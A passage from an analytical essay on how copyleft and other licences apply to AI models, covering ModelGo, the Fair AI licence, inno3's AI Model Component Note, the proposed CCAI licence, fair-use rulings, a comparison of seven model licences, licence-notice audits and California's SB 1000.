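Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *They’ve Stolen My GPL-Licensed Model!*, automated this kind of analysis. Their program, the MG Analyzer, takes a description of how somebody built and published a model, and lists possible licence problems. It works in three stages:

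1. The user describes the workflow in a short Python script, which the tool converts into a graph. Each item is software, a dataset or a model, in raw, compiled or service form. Actions such as combining, training, generating and publishing connect the items.
2. The tool applies rules for each licence. A rule specifies an action, the forms of the material that goes in and comes out, and the legal result. One rule for the GPL treats code that includes GPL code as a derivative. It needs a GPL-compatible licence, and publishing it triggers five requirements, including disclosure of the source.
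3. The tool compares these results with how the user wants to publish the work, and issues notices, warnings and errors.

The GPL's rules mention source code, not weights. The tool therefore has an option that extends "source code" to cover anything in raw form, including weights and collections of text. Duan and colleagues chose this broad reading to find as many potential risks as possible.

The tool also distinguishes between ways of joining models. "Combine" means that the result still contains each model in full, as when a system keeps several models and sends each question to one of them. "Amalgamate" means that parts of each model are mixed and cannot be separated. This term better describes averaging.

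In their main test, Duan and colleagues combined two models, sold access to the result as an online service, and separately sold text that it had generated. They ran this workflow under several sets of licences:

| Licences of the starting models | Selling access to the model | Selling the generated text |
|---|---|---|
| PhoBERT under the AGPL, CKIP-Transformers under the GPL | Two warnings to disclose source | No such warning |
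| PhoBERT alone under the AGPL, unmodified | No such warning | No such warning |
| One model under MG-BY-OS, Duan and colleagues' own copyleft licence | One warning to disclose source | No such warning |

PhoBERT is a Vietnamese language model, and CKIP-Transformers processes Chinese. In the first test, the AGPL spread to the combined model because it is compatible with the GPL and has the stricter rule for network services. Duan and colleagues found two ways around the AGPL: hosting a model without modifying it, or publishing only its output. They conclude that the GPL and AGPL "can be easily circumvented".

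These results reflect how Duan and colleagues read the licences, and a court might decide differently. They say that the tool's results are not legal advice, and that it would report fewer problems without the broad reading of "source code". The two escapes follow from the licences' wording, so they are more reliable findings than the warnings to disclose source, which depend on the assumption that the AGPL's rules for code also apply to weights.

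"Circumvented" is also too strong for the generated text, since the GPL by design does not cover most outputs. Duan and colleagues write that a licensee can close a GPL model "without violating any terms". If copyright protects weights, that is true of a modified model that the licensee runs behind a website, but not of one that the licensee distributes to customers.

### Licences written for models

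Duan and colleagues worked with a law firm to draft the ModelGo (MG) family of model licences. A developer picks from options such as attribution, non-commercial use and open source. MG-BY-OS combines attribution with open source, so derivatives must stay under the same licence and anyone who distributes them must supply the source.

Duan submitted version 2.0 to the Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source licences, in February 2025. Chestek (2025), a lawyer, criticised it in her reply, *ModelGo Attribution-OpenSource License, Version 2.0*. She could not tell whether the licence applied to a model alone or only together with its supporting code. She also noticed that it withheld database rights. If those rights protect weights, the licence might have accidentally denied users permission to copy the model.

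The project's website now offers a ModelGo "SA" (share-alike) option that does the same job as the earlier "OS" option. The licence text, from ModelGo (2025), grants database rights expressly and treats the gaps in the GPL as follows:

- Offering the model as a hosted service counts as distribution, even if the host has changed nothing. The host must make the model available to its users in source form.
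- Derivatives include all "improvements" and "modifications", which probably covers adapters, and also models that somebody distils from the original.
- The duty to share does not apply to ordinary outputs, or to the datasets used in training.

The hosting rule applies to more people than the AGPL does, because it also covers those who host a model without modifying it. A small charity that puts an unmodified model on its website to answer questions would have to offer visitors a copy of the weights. It could keep its own website code closed, so user programs would still fall outside the licence, but running the model for the public would carry obligations.

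The Freedom of Development Project's *Fair AI Public License 1.0* stays closer to the AGPL. It defines "modify" to include any training of a model or combining it with another. Anyone who modifies a model in this way and lets people use the result over a network must offer them the source, which includes the model but not the training data. A host that offers only a fine-tuned model may share just that model and keep its website's code private. Hosting an unmodified model creates no duty. The licence does not cover outputs, and contributors claim no rights in them.

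The Fair AI licence defines a model to include any byproduct of training "in the form of checkpoints or any other form", which seems broad enough to cover an adapter. But the licence lets people use the model under the AGPL instead. A company with a closed adapter could choose the AGPL, whose definition of modifying does not mention training, and rely on Rimini's case.

Even without that choice, a licence cannot turn an adapter into a derivative work by defining it as one. Unlike the GPL, the ModelGo and Fair AI licences require users to agree to their terms. But if an adapter contains no protected part of the base model, publishing it without sharing the source would probably be only a breach of contract under *MDY v. Blizzard*. The owner would then have no claim against people who passed the adapter on without having agreed to the licence.

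## Two proposals to extend copyleft to models

The ModelGo and Fair AI licences are for people who have trained a model and want to share it, while two other proposals are for people who write ordinary software. The French consultancy inno3 has drafted a note for copyleft programs that contain a model, such as a photo editor that uses one to remove backgrounds. A group at Yale University has proposed a licence for programmers who want some control over models that other people train on their code.

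### The AI Model Component Note

A photo editor can be licensed under the GPL while the model weights it uses to remove backgrounds come without the training code or any description of the training data. Users can read and change the editor's code, but they have much less control over how it removes backgrounds.

inno3 proposes to fix this with its AI Model Component Note, which it revised in June 2026 (version 1.1-draft) after comments from the Free Software Foundation and a network of lawyers at FSFE. A program's copyright holders would attach the Note to their copyleft licence to tell people how they read the licence when the program includes a model. inno3 cites Torvalds's system-call note as a precedent, but Torvalds was putting user programs outside the GPL. inno3 uses the same device to bring weights and training code inside it.

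The Note applies to any part of a program whose behaviour a machine-learning model determines, wholly or partly. The test is the role the model plays in the program, regardless of how the developer packages the model or whether it is "conceptually" independent of the surrounding code. inno3 explains that a model is a component if the program would not work as intended without it.

Suppose the photo editor is under GPL version 3 with the Note attached, and a camera company distributes its own version:

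- If the company trains a new background remover on its own photographs and builds it in, the model is part of the program, and the company must supply the full set of information about it.
- If it builds in a model that somebody else trained, it must identify that model precisely and document any steps it carried out itself. It does not have to obtain training data it never had.
- If the editor calls a model on a server through a public interface, the model is an independent work and the company owes nothing for it.
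- If the company puts an unrelated chatbot on the same disk, the chatbot is a separate work in an aggregate, like the retailer's payroll program.

The company could therefore avoid the Note, as web hosts avoid the GPL, by moving its background remover to a server.

### What the distributor must supply

The GPL's "corresponding source" becomes a list of six items in the Note:

1. a specification of the model's architecture;
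2. the weights, in a standard or well-documented format;
3. the source code for training, fine-tuning and evaluating the model, including the code that prepared the data;
4. the training settings, including random seeds where they would help someone repeat the run;
5. the training data where the distributor may lawfully pass it on, or a description good enough to assemble an equivalent dataset, or, for data available elsewhere, a list of where to get it;
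6. instructions for retraining or replacing the model and putting the new version back into the program.

The distributor must provide these in the form it uses itself, "without degradation". A company that ships a quantised model would therefore also have to supply the original 16-bit weights, if it still works from them. A distributor that cannot legally share something, such as personal data, must share the rest and document what is missing and why.

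All of this must reach users in the same way and at the same time as the program's source code. The Note also treats a contract or technical lock that stops users from studying or sharing the information as a "further restriction", which the GPL forbids.

### Whether weights are source code

The GPL defines source code as the preferred form of a work for making changes to it, and object code as any other form. inno3 considers weights equivalent to object code, because they determine what a program does but nobody can modify them without the information used to produce them. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) also says that weights are not source code, and reports no agreement on whether ordinary open-source licences can govern them. In TechTarget's *A legal minefield*, Fontana calls it "fairly straightforward" to apply permissive licences to models. Copyleft is harder to apply because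 it requires deciding what a model's source is.

inno3 overstates how hard weights are to modify. Anyone with the weights and the architecture can fine-tune a model on new examples without seeing the original data. Developers who do have the original data usually fine-tune too, since training again from the beginning costs far more. For a change of this kind the weights are the preferred form, which makes them source code under the GPL's definition. Programmers who have a program's source code, by contrast, hardly ever edit the compiled file.

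Other changes do require the data, as the toy function ax + b shows. Training it on two examples, that x = 3 should give 11 and x = 1 should give 7, produced 2x + 5. Suppose the second example was wrong and x = 1 should give 9. Somebody with both examples can correct the mistake and train again, which gives x + 8. Somebody with only the finished function can train it further on the corrected example, which gives 3x + 6. That function gives 9 for x = 1, but the further training has partly overwritten what it learned from the first example, so it now gives 15 for x = 3 instead of 11.

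Fine-tuning can damage a large model's earlier abilities in the same way. To remove the influence of a bad source, or find out why the model fails on certain photographs, a developer would usually want the original data. So the same file can be source code for one change and object code for another, and the GPL's definition, which refers to a single preferred form, doesn't settle which it is.

inno3 reports that the Free Software Foundation calls a machine-learning application free only if both its training code and its training data are free. The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI is less strict. According to The DropTimes' *Open Source AI Debate Moves Toward Provenance and Reproducibility*, it requires the weights, the complete training code and "detailed data information". The fifth item in inno3's list is close to this definition.

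A description is accepted because developers often have no right to give the data away. The Open Source Initiative points out that the EU, Japan and Singapore have legal exceptions that let people train on copyrighted works, so a developer may lawfully use a book that it cannot lawfully redistribute. Some training material isn't a dataset. Debian, a volunteer project that publishes a version of Linux, gives the example of AI agents that learn by playing Grand Theft Auto, a commercial game.

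inno3 compares its flexible rule on data to the GPL's rule on build tools, under which a distributor must supply the scripts that control the compiler but not the compiler itself. The comparison is not very good. Anyone can get a standard compiler and use it on thousands of programs, whereas a company's photographs exist in one place and determine what this particular model does.

Even with the data, people might not be able to rebuild the same model. Masayuki Hatta argues in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) that copyleft relied on a stable relationship between source code and the program built from it. According to The DropTimes's summary, a language model's behaviour also depends on its data, settings, software tools and hardware. Hatta proposes "reproducible builds", which let other people repeat the process and get the same result, as a technical counterpart to copyleft.

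The Note requires only that a skilled person be able to produce a "functionally equivalent" model. That is realistic for a background remover, which a hobbyist might be able to train on one graphics card. This requirement would be worth much less to someone who received a large language model and could not afford to train another.

### Whether the Note creates new obligations

inno3 insists that the Note "does not create new obligations" and only clarifies what copyleft licences already require. If the Note and the licence conflict, the licence prevails. The claim matters in practice because section 7 of GPL version 3 lets recipients remove any added term that amounts to a further restriction. The camera company could delete the Note and ignore it if it really did add something.

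The claim is convincing for some items on the list. If the camera company trains a background remover and builds it into the editor, the training code looks very much like a build script, which the GPL already requires the company to release. If the company withheld the training code, it would have trouble explaining why the GPL covers the code that compiles the editor's menus but not the code that produced the weights.

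It is less convincing for the functional test. Suppose the editor works equally well with ten different background removers and the company ships it with one. The two are arguably an aggregate under the GPL, but under the Note the model's conceptual independence is irrelevant. The Note defines "the Program" as whatever the licence already covers, presumably to prevent this problem, but that definition means the functional test can't bring in any model that the licence would have left out.

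The rule on data is hard to describe as a clarification, whether or not the photographs count as source code. If they do, the GPL already requires the company to supply them, and accepting a description instead makes the licence more lenient. If they don't, requiring a description makes the licence stricter, because a description of the data is not a form of the model, preferred or otherwise. The evaluation code raises a smaller difficulty of the same kind, since people can modify and rebuild a model without it.

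inno3's own explanation is not consistent on this point. It argues that with the Note attached, "the obligation arises from the license contract" and not from a legal question that is still in dispute. But if the Note made no difference to anyone's duties, the legal question would matter as much as before. The text of the Note also describes itself as adding "inclusions" to the licence's definition of corresponding source.

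The history of copyleft also counts against the claim. inno3 compares closed models to three earlier problems: devices that refuse to run modified software, network services that never distribute a copy, and closed programs that lock in a particular version of a free library. The Free Software Foundation addressed each problem by writing new licence terms. inno3 acknowledges this and says it is deliberately doing something different. Duan and colleagues' licence-checking tool is further evidence, since they had to add an option to it before it would apply the GPL's source-code rules to weights. They think software licences often lack clear definitions and conditions for machine learning.

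Torvalds's note is a poor precedent because he was limiting his own claims, and estoppel could hold him to that. An owner who announces that other people have a duty gains nothing if the licence doesn't impose it. The closest parallel in Linux is Torvalds's view that kernel modules are derivative by default, which makers of closed drivers have disputed for decades. The Foundation's FAQ is a better precedent because it includes broad readings of the GPL, such as its view of plug-ins, that many companies follow even though no court has told them to.

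The Note could still shift the burden of argument in a dispute over an ambiguous term, as inno3 says of Torvalds's note. It is weaker if only some of a project's owners have adopted it, because a company could reply that the others read the same licence differently.

A project that wanted to be sure of getting all six items could put them in a new licence, but other people's GPL code generally can't go into a program with stricter terms. The Foundation avoided this problem for the AGPL by writing a special permission into version 3 of the GPL, but inno3 has no power to do that.

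No court has considered the Note, and it has had little practical testing. inno3 plans to try it first on Hermine, a licence-checking program it helps maintain, but Hermine contained no model when the June draft came out.

### The Contextual Copyleft AI licence

The Note applies to a model inside a copyleft program, but not to the far more common case of a model trained on the program's code. inno3 cites Katzy and colleagues, who examined 171 million comments from the tops of files in training datasets. About 16 million declared a strong copyleft licence.

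*The case for contextual copyleft* (Shanklin, Hine and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Contextual Copyleft AI (CCAI) licence for programmers who object to this. A model trained on code under the CCAI licence would count as a derivative of that code. According to Digital Watch's *Yale proposal targets transparency gap in AI development*, the model's developer would then have to make key information about its architecture and training data freely available. In June 2026, DigiconAsia's *Digital ethics researchers propose copyleft licensing for AI models* reported that there was no final licence text. The text would have to settle difficult details, such as whether a single file of code is enough to trigger the duty and whether the duty applies to a company that only offers its model as a service.

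Share-alike terms on training data often disappear when somebody publishes a model. Share-alike is the usual name for copyleft on text, pictures and data. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) describes a model under Apache 2.0 with 21 listed training datasets, of which three were under share-alike terms and nine had no declared licence. The model's label showed none of this. Creative Commons, the non-profit behind the best-known share-alike licences, holds that a developer who follows those licences would publish a model based on such material under the same licence.

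Shanklin and colleagues evaluate their proposal in three parts:

- **Legal feasibility.** They conclude that current copyright law would permit the licence, but only if training on protected code is not fair use.
- **Policy.** They compare AI with traditional software and argue that the usual reasons for copyleft still apply. Programmers would have more control over their work, companies would have a reason to build open models, and fewer companies could call a model open while hiding how they made it.
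- **Benefits and risks.** They acknowledge that open models are riskier than most open programs, because people can use them to produce deceptive or harmful content. They therefore want regulation alongside the licence.

The second part probably overestimates how many open models would result. If a programmer puts a compression library under the CCAI licence, an AI company can leave the library out of its training data. That would keep the code away from closed models, which may be what the programmer wanted, but it would not produce a new open model.

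A licence in the GPL tradition lets people run the software for any purpose, so it can't prohibit deceptive uses without giving up one of the freedoms it exists to protect. Any limits on those uses have to come from outside the licence.

### How the licence depends on the law of training

Fair use is an American rule that lets people copy copyrighted works without permission in some circumstances. Judges consider the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much was copied and the effect on the market for the original. To train a model on code, a company has to copy the code onto its own computers. If that copying is fair use, the company doesn't need a licence and can ignore the terms of any licence on offer.

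American courts have not agreed on whether training is fair use. *Keeping the Internet Human* (Hollich, 2026) lists *Bartz v. Anthropic* as holding that it is and *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* as holding that it is not. Terms.Law's *Training on open source code* (2025) attributes the result in *Ross* to competition between the companies, since Ross had used Thomson Reuters' legal research material to build a rival product. A programmer whose compression library helped train a general chatbot is not in the same position as Thomson Reuters, but would have a stronger case if somebody trained a model mainly on compression libraries to replace them.

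Even if a court rejects fair use, it does not follow that the model is a derivative work. The court would have found only that the company needed permission to copy the code during training, not that the finished model contains any of the code's protected expression. Courts in Munich and London have disagreed about whether weights can contain copies. The two questions combine like this:

| | The weights contain protected expression from the code | The weights contain none |
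|---|---|---|
| Training needed permission | The licence can bind the trainer and everyone who distributes the model | The licence can bind the trainer, but not people who later pass the model on |
| Training was fair use | The licence might still apply to distribution of the model | The licence has no effect |

The case in the top right-hand cell is a serious problem for a copyleft licence. Suppose a company trains a model on a programmer's CCAI code and publishes the model with its data, as the licence requires. A second company then downloads the model, fine-tunes it and sells a closed version. The second company never copied the programmer's code, and the model contains none of it, so the programmer has no copyright claim against that company.

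In the EU, by contrast, exceptions for text and data mining let people train on works they can lawfully access unless the owner has opted out in a machine-readable form, as Creative Commons' *Copyright and Generative AI Issue Brief Jan 2026* (2026) explains. A programmer in the EU would therefore have to opt out before a commercial developer needed permission, which the programmer could then give on CCAI terms. But the licence would not reach everyone, because a German court held in *Kneschke v. LAION* that non-profit research bodies may lawfully collect works from the web for AI training datasets. Hollich also lists an Indian case, *ANI Media v. OpenAI*, as treating training as fair dealing, which resembles fair use, so a company that trained its models in India might not need the programmer's permission either.

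### The objection that a model is an independent work

inno3 objects that the CCAI licence could reach more than the software it covers. The Open Source Definition, which the Open Source Initiative uses to decide which licences to approve, includes a rule that a licence must not restrict other, independent software. If a model is independent of the code it learned from, the CCAI licence would break that rule. A contributor to *Distillation and OSS Licensing*, a discussion on the Initiative's forum, has a similar doubt about copyleft on models that come from learning behaviour and not from direct copying.

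A compression library of 20,000 lines, at ten tokens to a line, contains 200,000 tokens. In a training set of 10 trillion tokens, that is one token in every 50 million. Under the licence, training on that library would oblige the developer to disclose the architecture and training data of the whole model. A small amount of GPL code in a product can also have large effects, but the company can remove it and write a replacement. Removing one library from a finished model requires retraining it or using methods that only approximate the removal.

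The simplest reply is that the objection depends on the model being independent, which is the point in dispute. If the weights contain protected parts of the library, the model is no more independent than a modified kernel. This reply works best for a model that has memorised much of the library and poorly for one that has learned only general programming habits from it.

Szkalej and Senftleben (2024), in *Mapping the Impact of Share Alike/Copyleft Licensing on Machine Learning*, suggest that a purpose-made licence could permit training in exchange for a promise to share the model on the same terms. The model would not have to be a derivative work, because sharing it would be a condition of permission to copy the code. This is a better foundation than Shanklin and colleagues' claim that the model is a derivative work, at least where training requires permission.

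The promise would not bind people who get the model afterwards, as with A, B and C. Under *MDY v. Blizzard*, a company that broke the promise might be liable only for breach of contract. A licence that charges for training may also still fail the Open Source Definition, in which case many free-software projects would refuse to include the code.

Even if courts accepted the CCAI licence in full, most developers of large models could not meet its duty to make the training data available, since their data includes books and articles they have no right to republish. Depending on how much disclosure the final text requires, the licence might in effect limit use of the code to projects like Apertus, whose training datasets are all public.

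Share-alike licences can also conflict. If a model were trained on CCAI code and on an encyclopaedia under a Creative Commons share-alike licence, each owner could demand that the model carry their licence. Unless the licences allowed for this, nobody could distribute the model lawfully. Programmers avoid such conflicts by checking each library's licence before they add it, but a large training set can contain millions of works.

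Existing projects would find it hard to switch to the new licence. Linux has thousands of copyright holders, who would all have to agree, and even if they did, a company could train on the last version released under the old terms. Terms.Law reports that no court has held that a model must be licensed under the GPL because it was trained on GPL code. The main free-software organisations have been cautious about asking a court to decide, with some reason, since a loss would give AI companies a precedent to cite.

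### The Free Software Foundation and Anthropic

The Free Software Foundation has asked for a similar result without a new licence. In 2026 it called on Anthropic to release models trained on one of the Foundation's books.

Anthropic could release the models voluntarily or as part of a settlement, but the Foundation would have difficulty forcing it to. If training on the book was fair use, as the court in *Bartz v. Anthropic* held for other books, Anthropic did not need the Foundation's permission, and the book's license terms do not apply to the training. If it was not fair use, the usual remedies for infringement are money and an order to stop. A court would be unlikely to order Anthropic to publish its weights. Similarly, a company that loses a GPL case can normally stop distributing the program instead of releasing its own code.

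## How current model licences treat derivatives and outputs

Few developers have released a model under a copyleft licence. Many use Apache 2.0 or MIT, and several of the largest developers have written their own licences. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Discovery*, a study of models on Hugging Face, companies generally release their biggest models under custom terms and their smaller or older ones under standard open-source licences.

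### Seven licences compared

OpenRAIL-M was one of the first licences written for models. RAIL stands for Responsible AI License, and the M stands for model. The best-known version came with the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used much of the same wording for its earlier models, then switched to the MIT licence for R1 in January 2025.

Google wrote its own terms for Gemma, and Meta wrote a community licence for each generation of Llama, most recently Llama 4 in 2025. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, publishes its licence for Kimi K3 with the weights on its *Kimi-K3* page. The Linux Foundation and the PyTorch Foundation introduced OpenMDW in 2025 as a permissive licence for every part of a model release. Alibaba uses Apache 2.0 for most of its Qwen models.

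| Licence | What counts as a derivative | Outputs | What later recipients must get | Can the permission end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRAIL-M | Modified models, works based on the model, and models trained to imitate it | Developer claims no rights, but the use restrictions still apply | The use restrictions, the licence and notices | Copyright permission is irrevocable, but the developer may restrict use that breaks the licence |
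| DeepSeek's earlier licence | As in OpenRAIL-M | As in OpenRAIL-M | As in OpenRAIL-M | As in OpenRAIL-M |
| Gemma terms | As in OpenRAIL-M, but expressly not outputs | Google claims no rights | The use restrictions, the terms and notices | Yes, if the user breaks the terms |
| Llama 4 | No definition; users own the derivatives they make | No claim | The licence and a "Built with Llama" label | Yes, if the user breaks the terms or sues Meta over rights in the model or its outputs |
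| Kimi K3 | No definition | No claim | The copyright and permission notices | Not mentioned |
| OpenMDW 1.0 | No definition | No restrictions or duties | The licence and notices | Yes, if the user brings a patent suit over the model |
| Apache 2.0 | An original work based on the licensed one, but not a separable work | Not mentioned | The licence, notices and a statement of changes | Irrevocable, except that a patent suit ends the patent permission |

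None of the seven licences requires anyone to share training code or data, so none is a copyleft licence. None claims ownership of what users generate.

### Clauses that free outputs and programs

Gemma's terms come closest to Torvalds's note, because they define derivatives broadly but exclude outputs. A company that sells a manual generated by Gemma therefore doesn't have to give its readers Google's terms.

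OpenMDW doesn't rely on the meaning of "derivative". The *OpenMDW License Agreement, version 1.0* (in ScanCode LicenseDB) places no restrictions or obligations on using, changing or sharing outputs. Like the illustrative note for weights, it makes no exception for an output that contains the weights themselves. This gap does little harm, because at most it would let someone avoid a duty to keep some notices.

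Apache 2.0 predates these models and does not mention outputs, but its definition of a derivative excludes works that remain separable from the original or merely link to its interfaces. An agent that sends prompts to a Qwen model fits that description. An adapter in its own file arguably does too, although the GPL might treat it as part of the model. Like the GPL's output clause, this exclusion is part of the licence itself.

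OpenRAIL-M gives users less freedom with their outputs. The licensor claims no rights in them, but forbids any use of an output that would break the licence. If someone used Stable Diffusion to fake a photograph of a politician taking a bribe, they would break the terms even though the developer claimed no rights in the picture. A newspaper that printed the picture would not be in breach, because it never agreed to the licence.

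Kimi K3's licence exempts "internal use" from its special rules for large companies, but use stops being internal once a company makes the model, its outputs or its capabilities available to anyone else. A bank that uses K3 to summarise its own meetings is exempt. If it uses K3 to write the advice in its customer app, and the app earns more than $20 million a month or has more than 100 million monthly users, the bank must display "Kimi K3" prominently in the app. The advice itself carries no licence, and a customer can copy it freely.

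### Clauses that follow the model

OpenRAIL-M uses copyleft's method to pass on a list of banned uses instead of source code. Anyone who distributes the model or a derivative of it, or hosts either for others, must include the restrictions in their own agreement with the recipients or users. OpenRAIL-M therefore does not have the GPL's network loophole.

The list in DeepSeek's earlier licence, which the Open Source Initiative reproduces, includes:

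- military use of any kind;
- generating or spreading verifiably false information in order to harm others;
- fully automated decisions that damage a person's legal rights;
- exploiting the vulnerabilities of a group in a way likely to cause harm.

A software company could fine-tune such a model to read insurance claims, keep the training code and data secret, and sell the new weights on closed terms. But its contracts would have to forbid insurers from letting the model reject claims without human involvement, at least where a rejection affected someone's legal rights. Under the GPL, the company would have to supply the source, and the insurers could use the model for any purpose.

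Meta's licence mainly requires credit and restricts large competitors. Anyone who distributes a model built on Llama must start its name with "Llama" and follow Meta's acceptable use policy. Companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model need separate permission. Meta grants people and companies based in the European Union no rights to the multimodal models in Llama 4, which process images as well as text. The Free Software Foundation's definition of free software would not allow any of these limits, except perhaps the naming rule.

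Moonshot's terms have become stricter. Its 2025 licence for Kimi K2 was the MIT licence plus a paragraph requiring large commercial products to display the model's name. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, called the K2 licence a "janky modified version" of MIT. The K3 licence keeps the display rule and adds one for "Model as a Service" businesses, which sell access to a language model and give customers meaningful control over its inputs, parameters or training data. A company needs an agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if it or its affiliates run such a business and the whole group takes in more than $20 million over any 12 months.

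This applies even to a company that hosts only other language models, whatever the source of its revenue. For example, a telecoms group that earns billions from phone contracts and runs a small Qwen hosting service would need Moonshot's agreement before putting K3 in its customer-support chatbot. It could still use K3 internally, or through Moonshot's own products and certified partners.

The K3 rule resembles the dual licensing that Fontana described, except that Moonshot lets everyone keep their changes private and still asks large hosting companies to negotiate. The rule expressly covers derivative works, but the licence does not explicitly require a startup that sells a fine-tuned K3 to include the rule in its contracts. OpenRAIL-M explicitly requires this for its own restrictions.

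Two American companies have also recently released large models under their own terms. According to Chen (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open with conditions in October 2026. On 1 December, Amazon (2026) announced Ergo, which it describes as "fully open-weights". Cornelißen (2026), in *Amazon Ergo*, considers Amazon's licence more generous than its name suggests, but not open source.

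OpenMDW has attracted developers who want fewer conditions. NVIDIA said in May 2026 that it would use the licence for future releases in four model families, including its Nemotron language models. By the end of August, OpenMDW (2026) had counted 48 groups of releases from 12 groups of publishers, still a small number compared with Apache 2.0.

### The Free Software Foundation's objection

In April 2026, the Free Software Foundation's licensing manager called Responsible AI licences nonfree and unethical in a post quoted at length in Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses*. The manager's two main objections are that the licences do not require developers to provide what users need to control a model (such as the complete training inputs, training settings and source code), and that banning certain uses can stop people from using a program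 "for the common good". The Foundation would rather address injustice through strong copyleft, organisations that can enforce it, and public support for free tools.

OpenRAIL-M explains the reasons for its terms in its preamble. Its permissions come from permissive open-source licences, so that people can study and build on the model. It adds restrictions because AI can harm the public, and so that the developer can enforce the licence against misuse. The restrictions are also meant to carry over when people release modified versions under other terms.

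As the Foundation says, OpenRAIL-M does not guarantee anyone the training data or code. But neither does Apache 2.0 or MIT, and the Foundation accepts both as free software licences. The two sides' real disagreement is therefore about the use restrictions.

It is hard to know how much harm the restrictions prevent. A licence is unlikely to deter a government that wants a surveillance tool, and the developer may never find out. A university is more likely to obey, and its lawyers might tell a criminologist not to use the model to study whether crime-prediction software is biased, which is the kind of loss the Foundation has in mind. But a company that sells its products openly has a reputation and a legal department, so a developer could plausibly get it to stop violating the licence.

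In the United States, the developer would probably have to do so under contract law, because a ban on surveillance is not about copying or distribution and so would probably fail the test in *MDY v. Blizzard*. The duty to pass on the restrictions is meant to make each recipient agree to the contract. As with A, B and C, this stops working once one person in the chain leaves the terms out.

The restrictions also mean nobody can distribute a merge of an OpenRAIL-M model and a GPL one, for the same reason as with a ban on commercial use.

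### Which licences developers choose

The Open Source Initiative studied 20,069 models on Hugging Face with the word "open" in their names or descriptions, using data up to October 2025. It found no declared licence for 58% of them. Apache 2.0 accounted for 23.4% and MIT for 5.4%. The Stable Diffusion version of OpenRAIL-M was used for 111 models, or about 0.6%. None of the ten most common licences was copyleft.

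The Initiative also looked at the licences individual companies used. Google had 638 models under Apache 2.0 and 329 under the Gemma terms, out of 1,050. Alibaba had 236 Qwen models under Apache 2.0, out of 362. Meta had 70 Llama models, none labelled Apache or MIT.

Permissive licences were about twice as common among the most-downloaded models that Chae and colleagues surveyed as in the Open Source Initiative's sample. This is most likely because popular models come from organisations that at least fill in the licence field, whereas the Initiative's larger sample includes thousands of hobby projects. The Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* reported a similar pattern for the most popular models in 2026, noting that half of the ten most-used models in a Mozilla report had licences the Initiative had approved.

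### An audit of permissive labels

*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) checked whether datasets, models and applications labelled MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD come with the notices that these licences require people to keep. The paper uses "permissive washing" to mean labelling something as free to use while leaving out the documents that the licence depends on.

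They began with all 1.9 million models on Hugging Face in August 2025 and kept those with at least one "like", along with the models these were based on. They then traced connections in both directions:

1. They read each model's description to find the datasets that its developers listed.
2. They searched GitHub, the main site for sharing code, for Python programs that load the model, and dropped projects that no other user had starred.
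3. They joined the results into 124,278 chains, each running from a dataset through a model to an application.
4. They picked out the 28,724 chains in which all three carried an MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD label, and scanned the files for the licence text and a copyright notice.

| | Number checked | Full licence text | Copyright notice | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
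| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Applications | 16,408 | 91.9% | 76.4% | 74.2% |

Large organisations did no better. Of 462 datasets and models from 15 of the most-followed organisations on Hugging Face, only seven had both. The language model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which 907 applications depend on, has an Apache 2.0 label but no licence text.

Jewitt and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the design of the two sites. GitHub shows a project as a set of files, and programmers expect to find one called LICENSE. On Hugging Face, developers enter the licence in a field in the model's description, and most don't add a licence file.

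They also tested whether copyright notices are kept downstream when somebody does provide them. The dataset's notice was kept in 16 of 58 links from a properly documented dataset to a model. The model's notice was kept in 121 of 2,104 links (5.75%) from a properly documented model to an application.

Jewitt and colleagues warn that reuse without the notices may fall outside the licence, leaving the user with no permission. This seems too pessimistic about missing licence texts, since Apache 2.0 has standard wording and a user can add a copy from elsewhere. A developer who labelled a model "MIT" and then sued someone for relying on the label would also face an estoppel argument, similar to the one Torvalds made about his own note.

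The 5.75% figure does not measure infringement either. Jewitt and colleagues identified applications by the lines of code that load a model. Often such a line only names the model, and the user's computer downloads it from Hugging Face when the program runs. In that case the programmer has not distributed a copy of the model, and the duty to keep notices applies to copies. The program is like a web browser that runs on Linux. Similarly, a model has to keep a dataset's notice only if it contains some of the dataset or is legally derived from it.

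The audit's findings are more worrying for copyleft licences than for the permissive ones it covers. An author loses a credit if a permissive notice goes missing, but without a copyleft notice the next person may not know that they have to share their changes and, where the licence works only as a contract, may not be bound to do so. Developers who rarely include a standard text of a few paragraphs seem unlikely to pass on the six items in inno3's Note.

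### Whether a developer can end a licence

DeepSeek's earlier licence makes its copyright permission "irrevocable". xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made the permission for Grok 2 "revocable", so a business that builds on that model depends on xAI choosing not to withdraw it. The MIT licence has no term on revocation, and neither does the Kimi K3 licence, which Moonshot adapted from it. Lawyers often treat MIT as irrevocable, but if an owner tried to withdraw permission, the user might again need to rely on estoppel.

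A Californian law has turned this into a political dispute. The state's AI Transparency Act requires companies with widely used image, video or audio generators to mark what the systems produce as AI-made and to offer a tool for detecting it. A developer could comply, release the weights, and then watch somebody else remove the marking. The Act therefore regulates the licence too. In mid-2026 the legislature was considering a bill, SB 1000, that would revise these rules as follows:

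- The developer's licence must require licensees to keep the system in compliance, as far as that is technically feasible.
- The licence must let the developer end the permission of anyone who changes the system so that it no longer complies.
- If the developer knows that an identifiable licensee has done this, it must end that licensee's permission within 72 hours.
- The licensee must then stop using the system and stop offering it to others, including modified versions.
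- The developer has no duty to monitor what licensees do.

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, joined a coalition against the bill with Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs. In *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*, Kühn (2026), an opponent, says GitHub argued that a duty to terminate contradicts the principles of free and open-source licensing. Recipients of open-source software expect that nobody can take their permission away while they follow the licence.

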